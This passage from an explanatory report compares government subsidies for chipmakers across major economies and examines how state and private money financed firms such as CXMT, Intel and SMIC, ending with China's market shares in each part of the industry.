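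South Korea relies on tax credits and loans. In 2025 it raised the tax credit on large chipmakers' investment in factories and equipment from 15% to 20%, so a $10 billion fab now earns a credit of $2 billion. That April it enlarged its support package for the industry from 26 trillion to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion. Much of the package is cheap loans, so only part of it is a subsidy.

Estimates of Taiwan's chip subsidies can differ greatly depending on the method. Since 2023 Taiwan has let its leading technology companies deduct 25% of their research spending and 5% of their spending on new advanced equipment from their tax bills. Goldberg and colleagues found no Taiwanese chip policy, although an earlier study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had identified Taiwan as a major supporter of its chipmakers. The database Goldberg and colleagues searched records new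 announcements and misses tax breaks that have been in place for years.

India does not appear in Kennedy's table, but Goldberg and colleagues ranked it fourth by amount of money. They valued its 2021 programme at $17.5 billion, including $7.5 billion from schemes that cover electronics more generally. That leaves about $10 billion for chip and display factories, and the central government offers to pay half the cost of a fab. India had almost no commercial chipmaking when the programme started, and its first projects are for mature chips and packaging, so they will add little to the supply of AI chips for now.

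| Government | Kennedy's table, 2014–23 (billion dollars) | Left out or added later (billion dollars) | Form of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 142 | 47.5 | Capital of the Big Fund's third phase |
| South Korea | 55 | 23 | Package of 2025, largely loans |
| European Union | 47 | No reliable total | National aid, partly inside the 47 |
| United States | 39 | Roughly 77–107 | Tax credit, estimated from Samsung's case |
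| Japan | 17.5 | 65 | Plan to 2030, including guarantees |
| Taiwan | 16 | No reliable total | Tax credits |
| India | Not listed | 10 | Programme of 2021 |

Adding the two columns gives only a rough comparison, because the second mixes grants, loans and plans. With the lower estimate of the US tax credit, the other governments' support comes to about $350 billion and China's to $190 billion. China's total is still larger than any other single government's. But its figure is the least complete, because it leaves out whatever Chinese provinces, cities and state banks have provided since 2023. A full count would narrow the gap between China and the others combined, and might close it.

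### Support relative to the size of the economy

A government with a larger economy can spend more without making a greater effort. So the next table shows each government's ten-year total from Kennedy's table divided by its 2023 gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produced that year. The GDP figures are rounded.

| Government | GDP (trillion dollars) | Ten years' support as a share of one year's GDP |
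|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| Taiwan | 0.75 | 2.1% |
| China | 18 | 0.8% |
| Japan | 4.2 | 0.4% |
| European Union | 18.5 | 0.3% |
| United States | 27.5 | 0.1% |

China drops to third place. Including the tax credit would raise the US share to 0.4–0.5%, still well below China's.

Goldberg and colleagues similarly conclude that China is no outlier once its size is taken into account. They used a language-processing program to pick out industrial policies from the database, checked by hand which ones concerned chips, and attached a sum of money to each where they could. South Korea's programmes came to $51 for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP between 2010 and 2022, and China's to $42.

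China's GDP averaged $12 trillion over those years, so $42 per $1,000 means about $500 billion, three and a half times the total in Kennedy's table. The Big Fund accounts for $47 billion of it. Almost all the rest is provincial spending, as estimated by JW Insights, a Chinese research firm whose figures the Financial Times published in 2023. Goldberg and colleagues don't know how JW Insights arrived at its figures, or whether they double-count the Big Fund's investments. If the estimate is right, China has spent far more than the other governments together. The estimate is too uncertain to establish that, but it does show how much spending could be hidden in local budgets.

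South Korea's figure is doubtful as well. Of its roughly $78 billion, $72 billion comes from a single package of 2021, the Korean New Deal, a broad recovery programme that also paid for green energy and digital services. Kennedy's table gives South Korea only $55 billion. The ranking of the two countries survives a change of source, as long as both figures come from the same one:

| Source of the figures | China, per $1,000 of GDP | South Korea, per $1,000 of GDP |
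|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | $42 | $51 |
| Kennedy's table | $12 | $37 |
| Highest for China, lowest for South Korea | $42 | $37 |

Only the last combination, the least favourable to China, puts it ahead, and not by much. "No outlier" is therefore a fair description if the comparison includes South Korea and Taiwan. China does stand out when compared with only the United States and the EU, so the finding depends largely on two small economies that rely on chips more than almost any others.

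The study also looked for subsidies without relying on announcements. Goldberg and colleagues used an economic model and confidential industry data to estimate what it cost foundries in each country to make one more wafer. After accounting for everything else they could measure that affects costs, they treated any unexplained low costs in a country as a sign of subsidies. China did not stand out by this measure either. But the data run from 2004 to 2014, the year the Big Fund began, so they provide little evidence about Chinese support since then. The researchers regard this analysis as a proof of concept.

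Government support can also be adjusted for the size of a country's existing chip industry instead of its GDP. Chinese companies made 4.5% of the world's chip sales and US companies 50.4%, according to the trade association's 2025 figures, which Kennedy reproduces. Dividing the support in his table by these shares gives about $32 billion per percentage point of world sales for China and $0.8 billion for the United States. China is an extreme outlier by this measure, but a country trying to build up a small industry will always look generous on it, as South Korea would have in the 1980s.

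Adjusting for size helps to judge how unusual China's policy is, which matters in a trade dispute. Plain dollar totals, despite their gaps, are a better guide to how many chips the money can produce. A billion dollars buys more construction and labor in China, but machines take up most of the budget of an advanced fab, and toolmakers sell them at world prices whatever the size of the buyer's economy.

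### Counting measures instead of money

Some researchers avoid the problem of valuing support by counting subsidy measures instead. Martín Espejo (2026), writing for the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, looked at the share of these measures that cover advanced technology or goods with both civilian and military uses. Between 2009 and 2016 the share was 85% in China, 50% in the EU and 33% in the United States. By 2025–26 it had reached 98%, 70% and 76%. The United States and the EU have moved towards the kind of targeting that China adopted much earlier.

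These percentages show governments' priorities but not how much they spend. A count gives a grant of $1 million the same weight as a fund of $47 billion. It also makes open governments look more active than secretive ones, because researchers can only count what a government publishes. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025) notes that some studies based on counts found more industrial policy in advanced economies than in China, while studies based on the amount of money found the opposite.

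### What companies receive

Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to report their subsidies every year, but 117 of them reported none in 2025, up from 26 in 1995. The OECD (2026) therefore built a database of the subsidies companies receive, based mainly on the companies' accounts. The database, MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations), covers 525 of the world's largest industrial companies in 15 sectors, including chips, from 2005 to 2024.

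For each company and year, MAGIC's researchers add up grants, tax savings and the interest saved on cheap loans, using as the market rate what a borrower with the same finances would normally pay. The total, as a share of sales, is

subsidy rate = (grants + tax saved + (market interest rate − rate paid) × debt) / sales

A hypothetical chipmaker with sales of $10 billion receives $300 million in grants and saves $100 million in tax. It also owes $8 billion at an interest rate two percentage points below the market rate, which saves it $160 million a year. Its subsidies total $560 million, or 5.6% of sales.

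Subsidies across all 15 sectors came to $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of sales. The rate for chipmakers has averaged just over 2% since 2005, among the highest of any sector. The rate for chipmakers based in China reached nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022, according to the OECD. According to figures Kennedy cites, Chinese chip companies spend 9.2% of their sales on research and development, so their subsidies in those years were roughly as large as their research budgets. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* reports that chip companies in most regions have received more subsidies since 2020, but that the Chinese rate has remained higher.

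A high subsidy rate doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of money. US-based companies sell about 11 times as many chips by value as Chinese ones. If Chinese companies receive subsidies worth 10% of their sales, US-based companies would receive the same amount at a rate of 0.9%. Their actual rate is probably higher. If the world average is 2%, companies outside China would average about 1.6%, and at that rate US-based companies would receive almost twice as much as Chinese ones. This calculation is rough because it combines a 20-year average with a Chinese rate that covers two years, but US-based companies receive more in total on any plausible figures.

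But these dollars don't all come from the US government. MAGIC assigns each company to the country where it has its headquarters or does most of its manufacturing, then adds up the support the company receives in every country. So Samsung's US grant counts as support for a South Korean company, while Kennedy's table includes it in the American $39 billion. US chipmakers have also received tax breaks in Malaysia, Singapore and China. Chinese companies receive nearly all their support at home, so theirs is the only total that is a good guide to what their own government gives. MAGIC is therefore more useful for comparing how much support competing companies receive than how much governments spend.

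Part of the gap in rates also comes from company size. The OECD found that across all sectors smaller companies tend to receive more relative to their sales, perhaps because grant programmes have fixed budgets that don't grow with the recipient. Chinese chipmakers are mostly smaller than their foreign rivals, so their rate would probably be higher even if every government followed the same rules. But size can hardly explain the whole gap. Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese companies in the database received on average three to eight times as much relative to sales as companies based in OECD countries, including in industries such as steel, where some of the Chinese companies are very large.

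Changes in sales can also move the rate. Chipmakers received more subsidies in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by about 30%, so the rate fell slightly. If demand for AI chips makes Nvidia's sales grow faster than Chinese chipmakers' sales, the US rate will fall faster than the Chinese one, even if neither government changes its policy.

The database leaves out cheap land and energy. It also leaves out state equity investments, which matter more for chips and which the OECD is working on adding. Suppose the invented chipmaker also has $5 billion of state equity, and private investors would have asked for a return five percentage points higher than the state does. The state is then giving it another $250 million a year, and its true rate is 8.1%. Because equity is the Big Fund's main instrument, the database understates Chinese chip support in particular.

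The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets*, a 2019 study of 21 chip companies, does count equity. It put the companies' total support at more than $50 billion between 2014 and 2018, and found that below-market loans and equity were concentrated in China. To value the equity, the study compared each company's yearly profits with the return that investors in chip companies normally require, and treated any shortfall as support. Goldberg and colleagues object that a new fab makes losses for years before it pays off, so a yearly test can mistake a normal investment for a subsidy. They also argue that a fund should be judged on its whole portfolio, because a few large successes can pay for many failures. The study's figure for Chinese equity support may therefore be too high, while MAGIC in effect sets it at zero.

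MAGIC's estimates for China may also become less reliable. Many Chinese companies that used to publish a list of their grants now report a single sum under "other income". The OECD keeps the data on individual chipmakers confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of the Chinese rate of nearly 10% comes from one or two companies.

Chinese researchers have challenged the OECD's conclusions on different grounds. Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, studied more than 5,300 companies listed on China's stock exchanges. They argue that companies in the country's newer industries now grow mainly on profits and money from shareholders, and depend less on cheap credit. For chips, this is compatible with the OECD's finding that technology companies receive little of their support through loans. The argument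 does not address the grants, and it makes the missing equity more important because the shareholders may include the Big Fund, a provincial government or a state bank.

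## How state and private money finance chipmakers in China and the United States

Grants pay for only a small part of a chip factory in either country. Most of the money comes from investors, lenders and customers who hope to be repaid or get something else in return. These backers are mainly private companies and funds in the United States, while many in China are state-owned. This difference affects who loses money when a factory fails and how long a company can survive without making a profit.

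### Who pays in the United States

Venture capital funds back young chip designers and AI companies. Their managers raise commitments from pension funds, university endowments and other investors, spend four or five years buying shares in new companies, and return the proceeds after about ten. They expect a few big successes to pay for many failures.

This timetable suits companies that design chips, which need engineers and software but no factory. Groq, a Californian company founded in 2016, designed AI chips and had other companies make them. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Three months earlier, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion. The deal gave Groq's first investors a way to cash out within ten years.

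Venture funds are too small to finance a fab. Even a large fund, with $1 billion to invest, would rarely put more than $100 million into a single company, and a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion.

Established chipmakers pay for their fabs mainly from profits, and also sell bonds and new shares. Customers help by committing in advance, as Nvidia and the big cloud companies have done through long-term agreements with memory makers, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. The government also gives grants, and the Department of Commerce expected most of those under the CHIPS Act to cover 5–15% of a project's cost, according to Ebrahimi and Feng in *US vs. China Semis Industrial Policy*. Even with a 35% tax credit as well, the company and its lenders have to provide at least half of the money, and they bear the loss if the fab has no customers.

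South Korean chipmakers, which supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for American AI chips, are financed in much the same way. The government wants 622 trillion won of investment in a chip cluster south of Seoul by 2047 and expects Samsung, SK Hynix and other companies to pay for most of it, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

Chip sales are the industry's largest source of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. Much of this is for AI data centres, and Nvidia receives a good part of it. Nvidia's sales were $96.2 billion in the three months to late July 2026, about double those of a year earlier. Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers, which use their profits to build new capacity. No government planned this spending, and the four companies can cut it whenever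 they stop expecting AI to be profitable.

### Who pays in China

Chinese chipmakers also use profits, bonds and private investors' money, but they can turn to state banks, guidance funds and city governments too. Shanghai runs one of the largest guidance funds, which invests through other funds whose professional managers choose the companies. The city's equity funds of all kinds raised about 250 billion yuan in 2025, and 135 billion of that went to technology, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. Some cities also own large stakes directly.

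State insurers began financing chipmakers more recently. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reports that China Life, the country's largest life insurer, is setting up a 5 billion yuan chip fund with a sister company. China Life calls this "patient capital", the official term for money that can wait many years for a return, but the fund's eight-year term is shorter than a typical venture fund's. The Big Fund doesn't hold its investments indefinitely either, and by 2023 its first phase had begun to sell them through listings, mergers and share buybacks.

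Chinese chipmakers that go public usually list on the STAR Market, a section of the Shanghai Stock Exchange for technology companies. It opened in 2019 and accepts companies that have never made a profit. A listing raises money from the public for the company and lets earlier investors sell their shares after an agreed waiting period.

| Source of money | Who bears a loss | When the money can leave |
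|---|---|---|
| US venture fund | Pension funds and other investors in the fund | After about ten years, through a sale or listing |
| US shareholders and bondholders | The holders | Shares on any trading day, bonds at maturity |
| AI companies' orders | The chipmaker, if orders stop after it has built a fab | At the next budget, unless a contract prevents it |
| Chinese city investor | The city | No fixed date |
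| Big Fund and guidance funds | The finance ministry, cities, state companies and other investors | At the end of a fixed term, which the owners may extend |
| Chinese state bank | The bank, and ultimately the state | When the loan falls due, if the bank doesn't renew it |
| STAR Market | Public shareholders | On any trading day |

The city investor is the most unusual of these, because it can invest on the scale of a large company without having to pay anyone back by a set date. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, invested in the memory maker CXMT this way. Hefei's investment is also the best documented case, because CXMT's 2026 listing required it to publish its accounts and shareholder history.

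### CXMT from 2016 to 2020

CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, had already built one successful chip company, GigaDevice, which he started in 2005 with $100,000 of seed money. GigaDevice designs memory chips but owns no fab. Making DRAM required far more money, because CXMT would have to manufacture its own chips and compete with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Private investors found the project too risky in 2016, according to Cao's *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*.

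Hefei took on the ChangXin project, which was planned to cost 150 billion yuan in total, starting with a first phase of 18 billion (about $2.7 billion). The city's investment company paid 14.4 billion yuan, or 80%, of the first phase. That was about 23% of the city's budget revenue for the year, according to Li's *从长鑫科技看地方国资硬科技产业培育*, a study for the Chinese rating agency Dagong.

A venture fund would almost certainly have refused to finance CXMT. Hefei's contribution to the first phase alone was more than most funds have to invest in total, and CXMT had no product or customers. A fund might have backed Zhu Yiming to design memory chips for someone else's fab to make, but nobody with a modern DRAM fab wanted to share it with a new competitor.

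A subsidiary of the city investor built the plant and at first owned it, which kept the cost off the young company's books. In November 2018 the subsidiary exchanged the buildings for shares and became the sole owner of CXMT's predecessor. Production started in September 2019.

In two share deals in late 2020, investors valued CXMT at about 19.9 billion yuan, little more than the planned cost of its own first phase, after four years of work. In October the city sold 35.26% of the company to the investment company of a local development zone for 7 billion yuan. In December CXMT raised 15.65 billion yuan by issuing shares to the Big Fund's second phase, the phone maker Xiaomi's fund, investment arms of two state banks and others. The older owners' main holding fell from 69.01% to 38.59%, so the new shares made up 44% of the enlarged company, which implies the same valuation before the new money.

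A venture fund might have joined at that point, because CXMT had a working product and the price was low. Caixin Global (2020) reported that most of the money would be available only after CXMT had met certain conditions, a safeguard venture investors often ask for too. But a fund that had invested in 2016 would have had no gain four years into its ten-year term.

Hefei also gave up formal control. It moved most of its shares, together with the development zone's, into a partnership that Zhu Yiming manages, although his company owns only 0.01% of it. CXMT's *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025), a reply to the stock exchange's questions, describes the change. Previously, CXMT's finance staff reported their spending to the city's companies every week, and the city's asset regulator had to approve an equipment lease. Afterwards, the managers and a new board made these decisions.

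CXMT had reason to play down the state's influence in that reply, because it was trying to convince the exchange that nobody controlled it. But the city's representatives did not always side with the founder, Zhu Yiming. In May 2023, a director the city had nominated voted against more borrowing by a CXMT subsidiary because of the company's debts, while Zhu's side voted for it.

### The losses and the listing

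The hardest test came in 2023, when DRAM prices collapsed. CXMT lost more than twice its revenue that year and still invested more than before. These are the figures that Li takes from its prospectus, in billions of yuan:

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Cash from operations | Net cash spent on investment | Net cash from investors and lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | −9.2 | −2.0 | 26.9 | 39.0 |
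| 2023 | 9.1 | −19.2 | −7.3 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −9.1 | 6.9 | 72.4 | 77.2 |
| 2025 | 61.8 | 7.1 | 36.5 | 86.8 | 46.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 50.8 | 33.0 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 8.3 |

CXMT spent 185.2 billion yuan on research and plant from 2023 to 2025, about twice its revenue, and lost 21.13 billion yuan overall, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Its balance sheets suggest that it relied on creditors almost as much as on shareholders. Owners contributed roughly 111 billion yuan of new capital in that time, while debts and other liabilities grew by about 99 billion. Wang (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*, reports liabilities of 196.6 billion yuan at the end of March 2026, about half of total assets.

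Much of the new equity went into a subsidiary called Xinqiao. Hefei's investors and the Big Fund, among others, raised its registered capital from 5 billion yuan in February 2022 to 52.1 billion in August 2024. Hefei also gave Xinqiao a one-year loan in 2022, when CXMT was short of cash, and Xinqiao repaid it.

A venture fund started in 2016 would have been in its seventh year by 2023, and its managers would normally have stopped looking for new investments and kept a small reserve for companies they had already invested in. They could not have paid their share of 50 billion yuan in a single year. They would probably have pressed CXMT to stop building until prices recovered, or accepted whatever terms a richer investor offered.

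One private shareholder, the property developer Country Garden, had to sell its CXMT shares because it ran out of cash. In December 2024, a fund controlled by Hefei bought them for what Country Garden had originally paid, and their value later rose.

Even just before the listing, Hefei's return was unspectacular. Cao reports that estimates then valued CXMT at about 150 billion yuan. Counting their shares in the partnership, Hefei's city and development-zone investors owned about 35%, worth 52 billion yuan. If the 14.4 billion of 2016 had been all they paid, their annual return would have been

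(52 / 14.4)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 14%

They had paid in much more, so the true figure was lower. Venture investors want much more than 14% a year from their successes, because most of their other companies lose money.

CXMT listed on 27 July 2026 and raised 57.92 billion yuan. The company was worth 579 billion yuan at the issue price of 8.66 yuan a share and about 3.3 trillion when trading opened at 49.50 yuan, according to The Straits Times' *What is CXMT, and how did it become China’s DRAM champion?*. Hefei's paper profit exceeded 1 trillion yuan, according to *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'* (Zhu, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. A venture fund would have sold as soon as the rules allowed and given the money to its investors, but Hefei has no duty to do so. It will only know its real profit when it sells, and selling a third of such a large company would push the price down.

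The 57.92 billion yuan raised in the listing went to CXMT, not to Hefei, and would cover about eight months of investment at the 2025 rate. Some of it again came from the state, since China Securities Journal (2026) lists portfolios of the national pension reserve among the buyers. The Straits Times, citing the prospectus, reports that state-owned shareholders held 36.29% before the listing. Hefei's 35%, the Big Fund's 8.73% and the Anhui provincial investor's 7.91% add up to about 52%. The prospectus figure is lower, presumably because it doesn't count the partnership as a state shareholder.

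The issue price was 309 times CXMT's 2025 earnings per share, according to the China Securities Journal notice. It was less than six times earnings if first-quarter 2026 profit is multiplied by four. Which ratio is the better guide depends on memory prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, while shipments grew by only 11% in the last of them. Together, the three price increases brought the average price to 4.3 times its starting level. CXMT's operating margin was about 70%, so a return to mid-2025 prices would turn its profit into a loss unless costs fell too.

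Hefei's continued backing kept CXMT alive long enough to benefit from the shortage, and a private owner might well have given up in 2023. But the gain was so large in large part because of an AI boom that nobody in Hefei could have counted on in 2016.

### Where state money failed

Hefei succeeded with CXMT, but it has also had expensive failures. Li lists three: a plasma screen maker that had backed the wrong technology, a solar company that expanded at the top of the market, and a biotechnology project whose main partner got into financial trouble. Officials now check the technology, the market cycle and the partner before they invest. Hefei has also set loss limits for its smaller funds, so that managers need not fear punishment for every failure. Its seed fund may lose up to 50%, and a draft rule would raise that to 60%. Those limits cover small early investments, not one like CXMT, on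 which the city staked nearly a quarter of a year's budget revenue. Li doubts that many cities could afford to copy that investment.

Wuhan had much less success with Hongxin (HSMC), a company founded in 2017 to make 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. The planned investment was 128 billion yuan, but Hongxin's private majority owner reportedly never paid in the capital it had promised. Hongxin bought a lithography machine from ASML and soon pledged it as collateral for a bank loan. The district government took over the company in November 2020, and a few months later Hongxin dismissed its staff without having produced a chip commercially.

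Tsinghua Unigroup failed on a larger scale. Tsinghua University owned 51% of it, and lenders trusted that connection as the group borrowed to buy chip companies and build memory plants. It defaulted on a bond in November 2020, when it owed about 200 billion yuan. A court put it into bankruptcy restructuring in 2021, and state-backed investors took it over in 2022. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

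In July 2022 the authorities also announced an investigation of the Big Fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and they investigated executives of the firm that managed its investments. A venture manager who picks bad companies will struggle to raise another fund. A state fund's managers face less of that pressure and control money that many companies want, so they are more tempted to take bribes.

Rivalry between cities also wastes money. Ho (2025) explains in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* that officials' careers depend on local growth, so each local government supports its own companies at every step of the supply chain. Shenzhen, which is strong in design, is trying to build fabs to rival those of Beijing and Shanghai. Many companies expand even though they could not compete nationally, and prices fall.

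Ho thinks this duplication also explains some of China's success. Rival suppliers have to cut costs, buyers get cheaper parts, and occasionally a locally backed company such as CXMT or YMTC becomes a serious international competitor. The argument is stronger for mature chips, where Chinese companies can buy most of the machines they need. If several cities compete for the same few machines and experienced engineers, dividing those machines and engineers among more fabs could leave every fab worse off.

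### Where private money failed

Private investors often leave memory and foundry businesses when those businesses most need money. Qimonda, the German company Infineon's subsidiary and Europe's leading DRAM maker, went bankrupt in January 2009 after prices collapsed. A Canadian company's subsidiary bought roughly 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 for about €30 million, and later licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT. CXMT's managers have also said it obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. Much of the benefit of decades of privately funded research therefore went to the Chinese city that backs CXMT.

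In the United States, GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018 because demand from its customers did not justify the cost. Its main owner was Abu Dhabi's state investment company, so state ownership does not guarantee long-term investment. This left Intel as the only American company still trying to make the most advanced logic chips.

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, about 35% of its revenue. It cut its investment budget, stopped paying a dividend, laid off thousands of people and later postponed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or after. CXMT lost more than twice its revenue in 2023 but kept building. Cutting back may have been right for Intel's shareholders, since a fab without customers only adds to the losses. But a country that wants such a fab for security reasons can't rely on shareholders to pay for it.

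American finance has also concentrated an enormous amount of money on AI. Data centres provide more than nine-tenths of Nvidia's sales, and much of the demand comes from a few companies. If those companies cut their spending by a third, TSMC and the memory makers would be left with more fabs and machines than their customers needed. Some venture-backed AI companies would run out of money at the same time. China's state investors could keep investing through such a slump, as Hefei did in 2023, though CXMT's profits would also suffer.

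### How the sums compare

The ten-year total for China in Kennedy's table looks different beside what private companies invest.

| Sum | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Chinese state support, 2014–23 | 142 |
| TSMC's capital spending, 2025 | 41 |
| TSMC's budget for 2026, as of January | 52–56 |
| Chipmaking equipment bought in China, 2024 | 50 |
| Planned capital spending of four US companies, 2026 | 725 |

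TSMC spent almost three times as much in 2025 as the Chinese state provided in an average year. It also has clear spending priorities, while China divides its money among memory, mature chips, tools, design and several competing foundries. The four US companies planned to spend five times China's ten-year total in one year, but most of that money pays for finished servers, buildings and power, and supports chipmaking only through the orders it generates.

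SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, counts purchases of chipmaking equipment whether the money is state or private. By its figures, companies in China bought $49.6 billion of equipment in 2024, 42% of the world total, compared with $20.5 billion in South Korea, $16.6 billion in Taiwan and $13.7 billion in North America. China's total includes purchases by foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, and some machines that Chinese companies bought early because they feared new export controls.

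At that rate, ten years of state support would pay for less than three years of equipment. Either the published total leaves out a lot of state money, or Chinese chipmakers pay for most of their machines from sales, loans and private investment. Both are probably true to some extent. China already buys more machines than any other country, so a lack of money is not the main thing holding it back. TSMC spends less in total but gets more advanced capacity because it can order EUV machines and knows how to use them.

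### How the two systems are growing more alike

The US government paid $8.9 billion for 433 million new Intel shares, at $20.47 each. Of that money, $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion was for a defence programme. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Similarly, Hefei owns a large part of CXMT but has promised not to seek control.

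Intel is one of many companies in which the US government has invested. City News Service counts at least $27 billion of such investment in 37 private companies since President Trump returned to office, in fields from AI and quantum computing to rare earths. It argues that shares give taxpayers a better deal than grants, and cites Wisconsin as a warning. The state promised the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn more than $4 billion in incentives for a huge screen factory, which Foxconn then repeatedly scaled down. Taxpayers would have owned no part of the factory even if it had succeeded. The comparison is a little unfair, because a state can also make its incentives depend on the jobs and buildings that a company delivers, and taxpayers lose their money when a factory fails whether they bought shares in it or gave it a grant.

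City News Service also describes a recent Chinese shift from grants to equity, though the largest chip projects were already receiving state equity. The Big Fund began buying shares in 2014 and Hefei in 2016. Grants were never big enough to build a fab. Shanghai, for example, offered to reimburse 30% of new investment in tools, materials and design software, but no more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) per project. Insurers and more cities now buy equity too, with professional managers and fixed terms that increasingly resemble a venture fund's.

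The main difference is whether the state keeps investing when the first investment isn't enough. Hefei put more money into CXMT several times, including in the year of CXMT's worst losses. The US government has bought shares in Intel once, with money it had already set aside, and hasn't committed to paying for the next fab.

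## What the support has produced so far

Chinese companies have gained a large share of the simpler parts of chipmaking but a small share of most of what AI depends on. The table gives the share of the industry's value added in 2024, which is the value each activity contributes to finished chips. Kennedy reproduces the figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association.

| Activity | China | United States |
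|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | 28% | 2% |
| Wafer fabrication | 27% | 10% |
| Materials | 20% | 8% |
| Discrete, analogue and other chips | 14% | 38% |
| Logic chips | 6% | 73% |
| Memory chips | 6% | 22% |
| Chipmaking machines | 5% | 41% |
| Design software and licensed designs | 2% | 66% |

Fabrication and packaging probably count towards the country where the factory is, so Samsung's fab in Xi'an would count as Chinese. Logic and memory probably count towards the home country of the company that sells the chip. That would explain how China can have 27% of the world's wafer fabrication but only 6% of logic and memory.

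### Mature chips

The most widely quoted forecast for mature chips comes from Lily Feng, president of SEMI China. At a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026, she said China would have 37% of world capacity at 22 to 40 nm in 2026 and 42% by 2028, according to *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express. The figures repeated by TrendForce and others all come from her speech.

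Other measures give lower shares. Liang and Li's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* covers only foundries at a single node, which leaves out companies that manufacture their own designs. Feng expected China's share of capacity for all chips to rise from 20% in 2020 to 32% in 2030, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026).

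Until recently, many Chinese fabs made fewer chips than they had the capacity to make. SMIC used 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). In early 2025, it and Hua Hong were reportedly still cutting prices on mature chips to keep customers. By the second quarter of 2026, SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity, Hua Hong was running slightly above its rated capacity, and foundries across China were raising prices by 5–15%.

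AI caused much of this turnaround. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the surge in orders came mostly not from AI processors but from other chips that AI data centres need, such as those that manage power or connect optical cables. Kennedy warned in March 2026 that Chinese expansion could lead to a glut like the one in solar panels, but the boom has postponed that danger. Zhao expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Fabs that companies start building now may open just as the shortage ends.

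### Memory

CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker in 2025, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It sold 50.8 billion yuan of chips in the first three months of 2026, not far below its total for all of 2025, mainly because memory prices had soared. At that rate it would sell about $30 billion of chips in a year, or 3% of a world chip market that SEMI China expects to reach $1 trillion in 2026. Much of that share would disappear if memory prices fell.

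YMTC has moved closer to the technological leaders in flash memory. Flash makers stack memory cells in layers, and YMTC can build more than 232 of them. It also bonds the cells directly to logic circuits, a technique in which Kennedy credits it with real innovation. He places YMTC "somewhat closer" to Samsung and SK Hynix than before, while Ho puts it at the global frontier. Layer counts reflect technical skill, but a company can match its rivals' counts without matching their costs or output.

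AI servers also use ordinary DRAM and flash, but neither can replace HBM, which no Chinese company was making in volume in late November 2026.

### Chipmaking machines

Chinese toolmakers are taking sales from foreign makers of machines that clean wafers, etch them or deposit thin films, according to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026). Some of the Chinese machines can already work at 7 nm. TrendForce thinks the main obstacle to further progress is a lack of close cooperation with fabs. A toolmaker needs an advanced fab to run its machine for months and report every fault, but the fab risks its own yield by doing so.

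China is further behind in lithography. SMEE has replaced foreign suppliers commercially in i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and are older than DUV. In November 2026 it displayed a model of a new "dry" machine, which prints without the film of water used in the most advanced DUV machines. SMEE told Global Times, a state newspaper, that several units had run reliably at leading Chinese logic and memory makers and had helped to process over 10 million wafers. These machines are not for leading-edge chips.

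### Leading-edge logic

SMIC is the third-largest foundry in the world, after TSMC and Samsung. Kennedy puts its market share at 6% in mid-2025. The quarterly revenue figures he reproduces show its share at 5–6% throughout the preceding year and a half, so SMIC was growing only about as fast as the market. TSMC's share rose from 63% to 71% over the same period.

SMIC is also the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces chips at around 7 nm. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors more densely than its predecessors but is still in the 7 nm class and much less efficient than global rivals' processes (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Kennedy puts SMIC at least two to three generations behind TSMC and expects the gap to grow because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines.

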